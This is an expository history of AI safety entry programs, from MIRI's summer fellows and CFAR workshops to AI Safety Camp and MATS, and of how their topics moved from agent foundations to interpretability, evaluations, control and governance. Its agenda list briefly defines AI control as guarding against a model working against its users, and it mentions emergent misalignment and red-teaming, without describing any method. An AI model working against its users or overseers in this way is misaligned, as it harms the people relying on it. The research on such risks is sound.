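# How the research topics of AI safety entry programs changed, 2015 to 2026, and what drove the change

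## What entry programs are and how the field's agendas changed

AI safety entry programs are meant to prepare students, engineers and academics from other fields to research the risks of advanced AI or work on AI policy. They include camps, reading courses, coding bootcamps and mentored fellowships, and most last between a few weeks and a few months.

The usual account is that newcomers to these programs learned agent foundations (the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide) around 2015, learned to run experiments on machine-learning models some years later, and have more recently gone into interpretability, evaluations and governance. The field changed in similar ways over the same years, which makes the account more plausible but also harder to interpret. A program could have changed because its organisers adjusted to changes in the field, because its participants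 started work that others took up, or because different people were available to teach. Distinguishing these explanations requires a record of the field that does not come from the programs.

### Who chooses the topic in each kind of program

In a camp, small teams each carry out one research project, often part-time and online. AI Safety Camp is the main example. Participants choose their own topic or join a project someone else has proposed, so a camp's content depends heavily on who takes part and what already interests them.

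In a reading course, participants work through a syllabus and meet regularly with a facilitator to discuss it. The course has either no research project or a short one at the end. The syllabus writer chooses the topics and can include only work that researchers have already written up, so the topics lag somewhat behind current research.

A coding bootcamp teaches the engineering side over a few intensive weeks, in which participants build and train small models and then study their internals. The people who write the exercises choose the topics. They need tasks that a beginner can finish in a day and check against a known answer. This favours interpretability, which offers plenty of such tasks, over agent foundations, which offers few, however important anyone thinks each agenda is.

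A mentored fellowship places each participant with an established researcher, the mentor, for some months of research. A stream is one mentor or group of mentors, together with their participants and topic. The mentor sets the topic, or at least its boundaries, and usually has a large say in who joins. Organisers decide which mentors to invite, so they have a good deal of control over the topic mix (each agenda's share of a cohort's projects or streams) but very little over any single project. MATS, which started in 2021, is the best-known fellowship of this kind. Its participants are called scholars or, in recent cohorts, fellows.

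In practice the kinds blend. A bootcamp may close with a week of projects, and a fellowship may open with readings.

### The agendas

An agenda is a line of research with its own problem, methods and people. Seven of them matter for the history of the programs.

- Agent foundations covers decision theory (how to choose between actions) and logical uncertainty (what to believe about mathematical claims that one cannot yet prove), along with other questions about ideal reasoners. What probability should a reasoner give to a claim about the trillionth digit of pi before computing it?
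- In empirical machine learning safety, researchers train, test and modify actual models. Can a model learn from human ratings without learning to flatter the raters?
- Interpretability is the attempt to explain why a model behaves as it does, and its mechanistic branch works from the network's internal computations. Which components inside a language model make it refuse a dangerous request?
- Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where the capability or behaviour is dangerous. Could this model, left alone with a computer, break into a company's network?
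- Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. If two AI systems debate a claim in front of a judge who knows less than either, does the judge end up nearer the truth?
- Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its users and look for safeguards that hold anyway. How much useful work can a company get out of a model it does not trust?
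- AI governance is research on laws, institutions and policy for AI. Its technical part needs technical methods. How could an inspector verify how much computing power went into a training run?

Interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and control are also mostly empirical machine learning safety, since the work consists largely of training, testing and modifying models. The later shift in the usual account, from machine-learning experiments to interpretability and evaluations, therefore looks more like one agenda splitting into several than one replacing another. Governance is the only agenda in that account that was really new.

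### The field's own shifts, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda made up of an overview and six supporting papers on topics such as decision theory and logical uncertainty. MIRI wrote it partly for newcomers and hoped its open problems would guide researchers who wanted to start early on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

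The turn to machine learning also has a conventional date, mid-2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper recast the worry about misbehaving AI as problems that researchers could study in the learning systems of the day. One example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward doesn't account for vases. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley the same year. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic literature review, shows safety publications rising since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning explains part of the rise.

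Research on robustness and interpretability grew first. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) traced both areas for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it found that both grew much faster from roughly 2017, while reward learning (working out from people's behaviour what to reward a system for) grew less sharply.

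Language models became the field's main focus at the start of the 2020s. The clearest evidence is the founding dates of organisations listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Of its 15 groups under "LLM safety", 13 date from 2020 or later. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center all date from 2021. The list also reflects the next two shifts, towards interpretability and evaluations. Six of its ten interpretability organisations date from 2024. All three of its evaluation organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) date from 2023. The United States also set up its own institute in 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024.

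By the end of 2024, the change had reached MIRI, the organisation with which the period began. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of an annual survey of research agendas, describes MIRI as a policy organisation and refers in its editorial to a continuing "governance pivot". It also reports that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, put governance research at the top of its recommendations after four years of ranking technical safety first. According to the review, a parallel shift from alignment towards control, already noted in 2023, seemed to be continuing.

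The newest work is different again. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has a chapter on "model psychology", which collects studies of the values, characters and oddities of language models. One strand concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The chapter lists 64 outputs, almost as many as the 65 listed for all of theory, including agent foundations.

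### How large each agenda is

Founding and publication dates show when an agenda appeared, but they are a poor measure of how prominent it was. Three counts, each with a different unit, are useful for that.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* is the newest source. It used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to mid-2026. The model marked 2,328 as safety papers and sorted them into 17 areas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers blog posts as well as papers from the twelve months to November 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives staff numbers in full-time equivalents. The table combines the sources' categories to match the agendas above.

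| Agenda | Conference papers, 2019 to mid-2026 | Papers and posts, year to November 2025 | Technical staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 202 (26%) | 122 (20%) |
| Evaluations, with red-teaming | 341 (15%) | 183 (24%) | 100 (17%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 25 (3%) | no separate category |
| Control | 9 (under 1%) | 22 (3%) | 11 (2%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 8 (1%) |
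| Governance | 26 (1%) | out of scope | separate list |
| All areas | 2,328 | 772 | about 600 |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to see what it can be made to do. The review's chapter on using AI to supervise AI stands in for scalable oversight. Most of the conference papers missing from the table concern alignment training, adversarial robustness and safeguards.

Two rows are remarkably steady. Interpretability is the largest single agenda on all three measures, with between a fifth and something over a quarter of the total. Agent foundations has about 1% on each, which matters because a count of conference papers alone would be open to an easy objection: people in agent foundations mostly publish on forums. The review includes forum posts, and the share comes out the same. (A generous reader could put the whole theory chapter in that row, which would make it 8%.)

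The rest depends on what one counts. Control has almost no conference papers, but the review lists 22 control outputs in a single year. Governance has only 26 conference papers, but about 500 people work on it if one counts everyone on the separate list of non-technical staff, including advocates and forecasters. That list had 100 people in 2022, when there were about 300 technical staff. By this count, governance has grown faster than any other area and now has almost as many people as the whole technical side.

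All three counts are rough. The conference count leaves out workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, and is meant to show how safety has entered mainstream AI research, which is narrower than the whole field. Each entry in the review took about two hours to prepare, and one organisation commented that the titles listed for its own outputs did not exist. The review can also list one piece of work under several agendas. Its figure for the largest group, the teams at AI companies who train models to behave as intended, fell from more than 1,000 people in the 2024 edition to more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025, probably because the guess changed rather than because many people left.

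The compiler estimated the headcount from team pages, LinkedIn and intuition, and assigned each organisation to a single category, so 40 people at Anthropic all count as interpretability researchers. The historical curve is even less reliable because it assumes every organisation had its 2025 staff numbers from the day it opened. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, while the modelled figure is about 50.

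Change over time is harder to measure than present size. In the conference count, the number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and had reached 999 in 2026 before that year's NeurIPS. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) separately examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found a similar rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Its purpose was to show how little of this research deals with racial harm, but its appendix also breaks safety papers down by topic. It shows what looks like a steep fall in agent foundations, from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

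Half a percent of the 2020 total is about 35 safety papers, so agent foundations' 17.6% share was about six papers. Its 2025 share works out to about eight. On this evidence, agent foundations did not shrink at conferences, and its share fell because other safety topics grew much faster. A program that kept the same two agent foundations mentors throughout while growing in other areas would show the same falling share, even if nobody had turned against the subject.

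The two counts also contradict each other in the early years. Silva shows interpretability falling from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. In the other count, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it only in 2023. Different definitions probably explain most of the disagreement, since Silva put robustness of narrow or deployed models in a separate class outside safety. The samples are also small, with 26 safety papers in one count for 2020 and about 35 in the other, so a few borderline cases can change which area leads. The order of the agendas before 2023 remains unsettled, and so does any claim based on conference papers from those years that programs moved to interpretability before or after the field did.

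*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a wider definition of safety and counts about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly twenty times as many as the conference count finds over a longer period. The count is larger because it includes topics such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, which are among the main clusters in an earlier ETO post in the series, *The state of global AI safety research*. Few entry programs have taught those topics as AI safety, so the narrower counts are a better comparison.

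The AI companies that hire many of the programs' graduates have their own mix of research topics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The largest category, at 39%, is making better use of human feedback in training when people struggle to judge a model's output. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), testing, evaluation and alignment dominate company papers from 2020 to March 2025, and policy's share stays low throughout. A program that followed the companies' priorities would therefore have taught mainly feedback and testing, with a noticeably smaller share of interpretability than at conferences and almost no governance.

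None of these records is fully independent of the programs. BlueDot, which runs reading courses, funded the conference count, and Ryan Kidd of MATS supplied data for the headcount. MATS also ranks first among organisations in the conference count with 48 papers, ahead of the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42, although the ranking credits fellowships even when they appear only in the acknowledgements. Those 48 papers are only 2% of the total, and most growth now comes from elsewhere. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The field that a program might follow now includes a small group of safety organisations and a much larger group of university and industry researchers, and their priorities may differ.

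### Following, leading and tracking mentors

If programs follow the field, their content should change after the field's output and hiring do. Evaluations provide a fairly clean test because the three main evaluations organisations all date from 2023, so streams and course units on the topic should be rare before about 2024 and appear from then on. Programs of different kinds should also move in the same direction at about the same time, since their organisers are watching the same field. Agent foundations should have shrunk to near the 1% share it has outside the programs.

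If programs lead the field, a topic appears in participants' projects before it appears in the work of people with no tie to the program. An early date is weak evidence of this, because two groups can have the same idea independently. Stronger evidence would be a project that became a paper others built on, or a participant who took the topic to a company or founded an organisation around it. The 48 papers from MATS show that a fellowship can produce a lot of research, but not whether any agenda started there.

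The remaining explanation is that programs teach what their available mentors work on, so the content changes when the mentors change or one of them switches topics. Its most distinctive prediction is that two fellowships with different mentors should have different topic mixes in the same year, whatever the field is doing. Likewise, a program that keeps an agent foundations mentor should keep producing agent foundations projects even if the agenda has shrunk elsewhere. Mentors explain less about the content of reading courses and bootcamps, unless the people who write the syllabus or exercises fill the mentor's role.

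A program can follow the field, lead it and track its mentors at the same time. Following and leading describe when a program takes up a topic, while tracking mentors describes how the topic gets chosen, and mentors are themselves part of the field. Suppose a company researcher moves from robustness to interpretability and takes on scholars the next summer. The program has then both followed the field and tracked its mentor. If the researcher gives the scholars an idea that was too speculative to spend company time on, and it works, the program has also led. Even when one project in fifty leads the field, the topic mix as a whole can follow it.

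Shared causes also make it harder to tell which group changed first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants, mentors, funders and employers all had the same reason to turn to language models, and which group's records show the shift first may depend mostly on who keeps better records. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are therefore more informative, such as when organisers wanted one mix of topics but got another because of which mentors agreed to take part.

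Publication delay also biases comparisons between programs and conference papers. A paper presented at NeurIPS in December reports experiments from the months before its submission in May, while a program posts its project list on the first day. If both groups began the same work in the same week, the program would still appear to be ahead by most of a year. A lead shorter than that is therefore not evidence that the program led.

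## Agent foundations: MIRI's own programs and their successors

MIRI is the simplest case for studying what determines a program's content, because it wrote the research agenda, taught it and hired some of the people it taught. It did not have to persuade outside mentors or satisfy other employers, so it is useful to check how quickly its programs changed when its research did.

### The summer fellows programs

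The first MIRI Summer Fellows Program took place from July 7 to 26, 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking, ran it for MIRI. The organisers had the idea late, and when they first advertised the program they didn't know whether they would find the 14 good participants they needed. They thought they couldn't have run it a year earlier, because AI risk had only just become respectable enough to interest many mathematicians. They looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites.

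CFAR promised to build four skills. It made the same promise, in the same words, for the 2018 run, and CFAR and MIRI's *AI Summer Fellows Program* lists what the four were by then:

- CFAR's own rationality techniques
- careful reasoning about philosophically confusing questions, applied to the foundations of AI
- forecasting AI and the effects of attempts to align it
- technical alignment research, with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory

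Only the last of these is agent foundations in the strict sense. The timetable in MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) has a similar balance. That year 14 people, from undergraduates to assistant professors, came for 16 days, including days off. They spent four days on a CFAR retreat, two on a course in MIRI's agenda, three on joint research, and three on a mixture of forecasting practice, planning and conversations with MIRI researchers. The course and joint research, the parts spent on the agenda itself, took up five of the twelve working days.

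The fellows program seems to have been partly a way to recruit researchers. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) presented it as a chance for staff and potential collaborators to get to know each other while working on open problems. The 2015 run had already produced one full-time and two part-time researchers for MIRI. That was a lot for an organisation whose core research team grew from three people to six that year, according to MIRI's annual review (Malo, 2016). Malo wrote that the fellows program and six summer workshops together led to job offers for two attendees. One of them, Scott Garrabrant, joined in December 2015 and soon afterwards developed logical induction, MIRI's best-known result on logical uncertainty.

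MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* records $250,000 over three years from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, for workshops and research on the open problems in MIRI's agenda. This outside funding therefore reinforced the programs' focus on that agenda.

### What participants studied

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who wrote MIRI's agenda, divided the problems into three parts. The largest, highly reliable agent designs, covers decision theory and logical uncertainty as well as two less familiar topics:

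- Realistic world-models. Standard theories of ideal learning place the learner outside the world, exchanging signals with it. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it is trying to learn about, and nobody had a formal account of what good learning means in that position.
- Vingean reflection. How can a system justify trusting a successor that is smarter than it is, when it can't work through the successor's reasoning in advance?

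The second part, error-tolerant agent designs, is about systems that let their operators correct them. The third, value specification, is about how a system could learn what to value. Malo ranked corrigibility, the main error-tolerance problem, as a medium priority for 2015 and value learning as a low one. In practice, MIRI mostly worked on the first part.

One problem about world-models is what Soares and Fallenstein call ontology identification. Suppose someone tells a machine to make as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. The machine's model of the world may contain no atoms, because it has learned some deeper physics or because it represents everything as an abstract computation. The problem is to work out which features of that model count as diamond.

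In the autumn of 2015 MIRI also took the agenda to UC Berkeley. MIRI's *PDTAI* (2015) announced a weekly seminar there on provability, decision theory and AI, organised by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Andrew Critch. The seminar was about how an agent should behave if it came across mathematical proofs about its own behaviour or that of others.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point instead of 2. In a variant of the game, the players are computer programs, and each can read the other's source code before choosing.

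A program could cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. This works, but one extra blank line in the other program's code prevents cooperation. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. A third kind of program, usually called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

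When two FairBots, A and B, meet, they both cooperate, even though the situation looks circular and it might seem that neither would find a proof and both would defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the claim that A and B both cooperate.

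1. Suppose P is provable. Then there is a proof that B cooperates and a proof that A cooperates.
2. A searches for the proof about B and cooperates if one exists. B does the same with the proof about A. So both cooperate, which is what P claims.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
4. Each program therefore finds its proof and cooperates.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation. It cooperates only after proving that the other program will, so as long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never gets 0. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof, defects and gets 1. It gets only 2 against a program that always cooperates, when defecting would have earned 3.

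The argument assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, which Malo counts among the 2015 results. He used it to show that a wide range of bounded programs can reach the same unexploitable cooperation. MIRI had expected this, so the work was valuable mainly for confirming it and for providing new tools.

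A problem like this suited a short program for mathematicians because it requires logic but no trained models, and participants can learn the set-up in an afternoon and soon reach unsolved questions. One is how a program should reason about an action that it can prove it won't take. At MIRI's first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture connecting this question with the lengths of proofs. Others revised it, and Sam Eisenstat then showed that both versions were false.

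The same problem also shows why outsiders had doubts. It is about programs that choose by searching for proofs, which the fastest-improving AI systems of the time did not do.

### Dewey's assessment and MIRI's reply

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, quantified that doubt in an assessment of the first part of the agenda, highly reliable agent design. As he understood MIRI's case, people might not be able to intervene once advanced AI systems became capable enough, even small design mistakes could then be catastrophic, and developers without a satisfying account of how a system ought to reason would probably make such mistakes. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, had written up the motivations a few months before, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

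Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 25% chance that the work would apply to early advanced systems. After accounting for how few AI researchers supported it, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He was also about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Allowing for that research lowered his estimate to around 10%, the figure he thought should guide funding.

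Dewey's reasons were partly about track record. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Open Philanthropy had also asked computer science professors to review five of MIRI's papers in this area, and after reading the reviews it thought the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey considered whether AI researchers were unenthusiastic because of MIRI's odd position outside academia, since he believed philosophers had been slow to take up its decision theory even though it was good philosophy. He didn't think this was the explanation, mainly because his own technical advisers understood the arguments well and still weren't convinced.

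Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. He thought highly reliable agent design was much worse for this purpose, because so few AI researchers cared about it. But he also thought hardly anyone else would fund the work if MIRI's supporters didn't, so he favoured keeping it at about its existing size and was ambivalent about helping it grow.

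Soares replied that Dewey had summarised the case decently, though he would describe the dangerous mistakes differently. He meant choices that look minor early on but are very hard to undo, such as the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. He didn't expect AI code to be free of bugs, and thought a flawed design would most likely not work at all or be obviously misaligned. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to reason about things it hasn't had time to compute, and its designers should understand how it does so. He thought that understanding would be hard to improvise late in a project.

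Dewey wanted an example of a specific failure that one of these topics would prevent. Soares answered that the connection was rarely so direct. He said that a basic understanding of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, for instance, would make many failures easier to address, including deception.

Dewey thought the work was least likely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the day. The leading systems since then have been large trained neural networks, which supports him on this narrower point. That evidence doesn't settle Soares's broader worry that people would build powerful systems without understanding them.

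### MIRI changes direction, and its programs follow unevenly

MIRI had begun to diversify its research topics a year before Dewey's assessment. In May and June 2016 it held a 22-day colloquium at its office with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. The topics included transparency, robustness and how to specify preferences, and the workshop on preferences drew the most excitement. Some participants built small test environments for learning agents, based partly on ideas from Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who both worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Because MIRI invited outsiders, the mix of topics differed noticeably from what it taught its own fellows that summer.

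That July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. It had eight lines of research, including how to train a system to notice and report ambiguous cases. Half of the research team would move to the new agenda and half would stay with agent foundations (MIRI, 2016). In a public question session that October, Soares denied that this was a change of strategy and called it a natural result of hiring researchers who had their own views of the problem (MIRI, 2016). Taylor was leading the new work.

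MIRI dropped the agenda when Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left, according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, which is a personal wiki and so not the firmest source. The agenda also seems to have had little effect on the fellows program, whose 2018 crash courses still covered reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory, two years after half the team had supposedly moved to the agenda. If the wiki is right, the agenda began and ended with two people at a single organisation, as one would expect if topics depend on who is available to teach them.

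MIRI's next change soon reached the programs. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought human-level AI might come sooner than they had believed. By the end of that year, MIRI (2017) was looking for exceptional software engineers to try out ideas in working code. CFAR and MIRI ran the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop in February 2018, and seven more followed that year, according to Timelines Wiki.

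Soares (2018) explained the reasoning publicly that November in *2018 Update*. The new research meant building software to test MIRI's intuitions, including a search for alternatives to gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks) that would be easier to understand and align. The aim was still what Soares called deconfusion, which roughly means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but now it could use good engineers from many backgrounds.

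The workshops closely matched MIRI's need for engineers. MIRI wrote much of its new code in Haskell, a functional programming language, and its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* lists the functional programming community among the groups it drew participants from. The research changed first, then MIRI needed engineers, then the workshops began, all within about a year. The public explanation came last, so anyone dating the change from published documents would wrongly conclude that the workshops came before the new research.

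In the same post, Soares also announced that MIRI would by default no longer publish its new results. Outside mentors and reading courses couldn't teach unpublished research, so the only way to learn the new agenda was to be hired by MIRI. The workshops couldn't teach much of it either. According to CFAR (2019), about half of the curriculum was rationality material and half was general discussion of the alignment problem, and it included approaches from outside MIRI, such as that of Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI.

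The fellows program continued alongside the workshops. CFAR had run it in September 2017 under a new name, though *AI Summer Fellows Program* presents it as a continuation of the previous two summers' programs. By 2019 it had its old name back. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019) compares the two programs. The fellows program lasted two weeks, ran once a year and leaned towards mathematics, while the workshops lasted five days, ran about every two months and leaned towards computer science. The fellows program was also aimed more at people interested in embedded agency, a newer name for problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. By then MIRI had two research programs, each with its own entry program.

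CFAR's figures suggest that the arrangement worked, at least for MIRI. By December 2019 MIRI had hired six people from the workshops. Twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, including some at OpenAI and Oxford, and CFAR thought the workshops had played a real part in nine of these cases. It also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading organisations and found that 38 had attended a CFAR workshop of any kind, but it credited workshops with a non-trivial role in the careers of at least 15 of them. The 15 is the better guide to the workshops' effect, since people already in the field also attended. Both numbers are CFAR's own estimates, published while it was raising money, but CFAR acknowledged that MIRI had benefited disproportionately and that people who thought little of MIRI's work should discount them.

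The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and by 2023 MIRI still had no more planned. MIRI's hiring also seems to have stalled, though the evidence here is one person's experience. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* is a software engineer's account of applying that February, being told that MIRI would be in touch when the pandemic allowed it to hire again, and never hearing back.

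When MIRI turned to policy and public outreach in 2024, one commenter on MIRI (2024) wondered whether staff recruited for their technical skills could make the switch. MIRI's next entry program is a technical governance fellowship for five to twenty people in 2026. The subject is new, but the fellowship is partly a way to recruit, as MIRI's earlier programs were. *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship* lists finding potential full-time staff as one of its aims.

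### Theory in other people's programs

After 2020, newcomers to agent foundations had to look outside MIRI's own programs, mostly to a single mentor, stream or track within a broader program. MATS, for example, has had theory mentors.

Refine was an exception, a program devoted to conceptual alignment research. Adam Shimi, an AI Safety Camp alumnus, set it up. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Steiner (2022) saw it as filling a gap left by the camp's format.

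Vanessa Kosoy is a 2026 mentor for PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a summer fellowship. She offered to supervise fellows on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical approach to alignment, with a possible paid research fellowship afterwards, if funding allows, at CORAL, an organisation devoted to that agenda. This continues MIRI's old arrangement on a very small scale, with one mentor supplying the agenda, the teaching and perhaps the job.

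The Moonshot Alignment Program of August 2025 was a five-week research sprint. Kumar (2025), in *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*, lists agent foundations theory as the first of the program's four tracks. Participants joined small teams and chose from vetted research directions. The mentors included Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth. With a few days to go, 166 people had applied. Even in this program, Kumar expected teams to run experiments to see whether their approaches generalised.

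Malo's 2015 list of MIRI's paid research associates included both Demski and Kosoy. In 2025, when MIRI no longer taught agent foundations, people it had paid to work on the subject were still introducing newcomers to it. A program that followed the wider field would have had little reason to include so small an agenda, and the programs that did include it had found a mentor who worked on it.

Programs for unconventional work don't necessarily help theory. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers eight paid weeks on "neglected approaches" to alignment, supplies computing power and expects every team to work towards a public write-up. It also asks for a strong machine-learning background, so someone whose main strength was mathematical logic would have trouble getting in.

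### Do programs favour problems that newcomers can finish?

The shortage of theory in later programs may reflect how they work as well as what their organisers believe. After interviewing AI Safety Camp participants and mentors, Steiner offered an explanation based on the programs' fixed length. Every team must have something to present on the same day, so it makes sense to choose work whose duration is predictable. Engineering projects are easier to schedule than conceptual research, which involves a lot of trial and error. A program can therefore drift towards machine learning without anyone deciding that theory matters less. Shortness alone shouldn't change the mix of topics, because every agenda has easy projects.

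Steiner thinks more supervision might not help much, because mentors' ideas also vary in quality and in how long they take to work out.

MIRI's programs complicate this. They were even shorter than the camp, at two or three weeks, and their research content was almost entirely conceptual, but no one had to finish anything. The 2016 fellows had three days of joint research, which was enough for MIRI to see how they thought, and those who impressed it could continue as employees. Participants who have to show a finished project to some other employer are under much more pressure to choose one they can finish. If this is right, a fixed deadline combined with the need for a result pushes out theory, and a program can avoid this by removing either one.

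The camp's coordinator replied to Steiner along similar lines. He thought that conceptual work in groups might go better in person, where people can talk spontaneously and draw on flip charts, and he expected editions on less-explored research areas to be longer or more intensive. He also pointed out that at least half of the teams in the edition then under way had explored angles other than those their mentors had planned.

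It is also debatable whether choosing tractable problems is a fault. Soares and Fallenstein made tractability the first of their four criteria for the 2015 agenda. They wanted concrete problems that allowed immediate progress, that few others were working on, that bore on alignment specifically and that people couldn't safely leave to an AI system. So the founders of the theoretical agenda also chose problems they could make progress on, and they disagreed with the empirical side about which tractable problems would matter for advanced AI.

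Dewey didn't think a research direction could be justified merely because it attracted people. He held that field-building works only if the work is among the most promising available, and he believed that learning from human examples and feedback met that standard better than agent foundations did. To someone who agrees with him, programs that drift towards machine learning are improving. Steiner's mechanism may well be real, but whether it does any harm depends on how much one expects from theory, and his interviews can't settle that. They also don't show how much of the drift comes from fixed deadlines and how much from applicants who already wanted to do machine learning.

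### Fewer theorists, or a smaller share?

The number of conference papers on agent foundations didn't collapse, and the number of people working on it doesn't seem to have either. At the end of 2015, MIRI had six full-time researchers and at least as many paid associates who worked for it part-time from other institutions. That is about as many people as the 2025 headcount lists for agent foundations across the whole field, but the two figures don't cover quite the same thing, so they can't show a rise or a fall. Agent foundations' share of the field did shrink, from perhaps an eighth in 2015 to about 1%, almost entirely because the rest of the field grew.

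The absolute number of places for newcomers probably fell. In 2018 MIRI and CFAR advertised a summer program for 20 to 24 people, with crash courses in decision theory and logical uncertainty, in addition to the workshops for computer scientists. After early 2020 they ran neither. Later mentors and tracks may have restored some of these places, but a mentor usually takes a handful of people at most. The drop came after the field's turn to machine learning. MIRI was still running its theory program in 2019, three years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the places disappeared when MIRI stopped teaching.

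## AI Safety Camp: from participants' topics to mentors' topics

AI Safety Camp began in 2018, while MIRI was still running its summer program. MIRI looked for people who could work on its agenda, whereas the camp's organisers brought people together and let them decide what to work on. The organisers later let mentors choose the topics, and then people who applied to lead their own projects. If a program's content depends on who chooses the topics, the camp's projects should have changed after each of these switches.

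### Who chose, edition by edition

For the first camp, people who already knew the field well sent in research proposals and formed teams around the ones they liked. The camp's coordinator called this a grassroots format in his reply to Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*.

At the next few editions, the organisers admitted people who had spent less time thinking about what to research. Teams still chose a topic first and could then approach someone on a list of willing mentors, but only a few teams at each camp found a suitable mentor. The fifth edition, which ran online for four months in 2021, was the last of this kind. According to AI Safety Camp, its six teams agreed on a proposal, prepared together online and then did the research in short, intensive sprints.

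Mentors began choosing the topics at the sixth edition, which ran online from January to June 2022. Each mentor picked an open problem, and people applied to work on it. The coordinator said the organisers had changed the format to serve mentors better, though mentors' reactions were mixed, with about three somewhat to very positive and about three a little negative. The organisers planned an experimental edition for that autumn. They would invite about six experienced people, mostly past participants, to gather independent researchers in Europe for two months and work on neglected topics.

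Since the eighth edition, in 2023, each project has had a research lead, now called a project lead, who proposes the topic and works on it with the team. AI Safety Camp set out the steps for the 2024 edition:

1. Someone with a project idea and some research experience applies to be a lead.
2. The organisers help turn the idea into a plan that suits the camp.
3. Once the plans are ready, other people apply to join the teams.
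4. The lead reads the applications, picks the team and directs the work.

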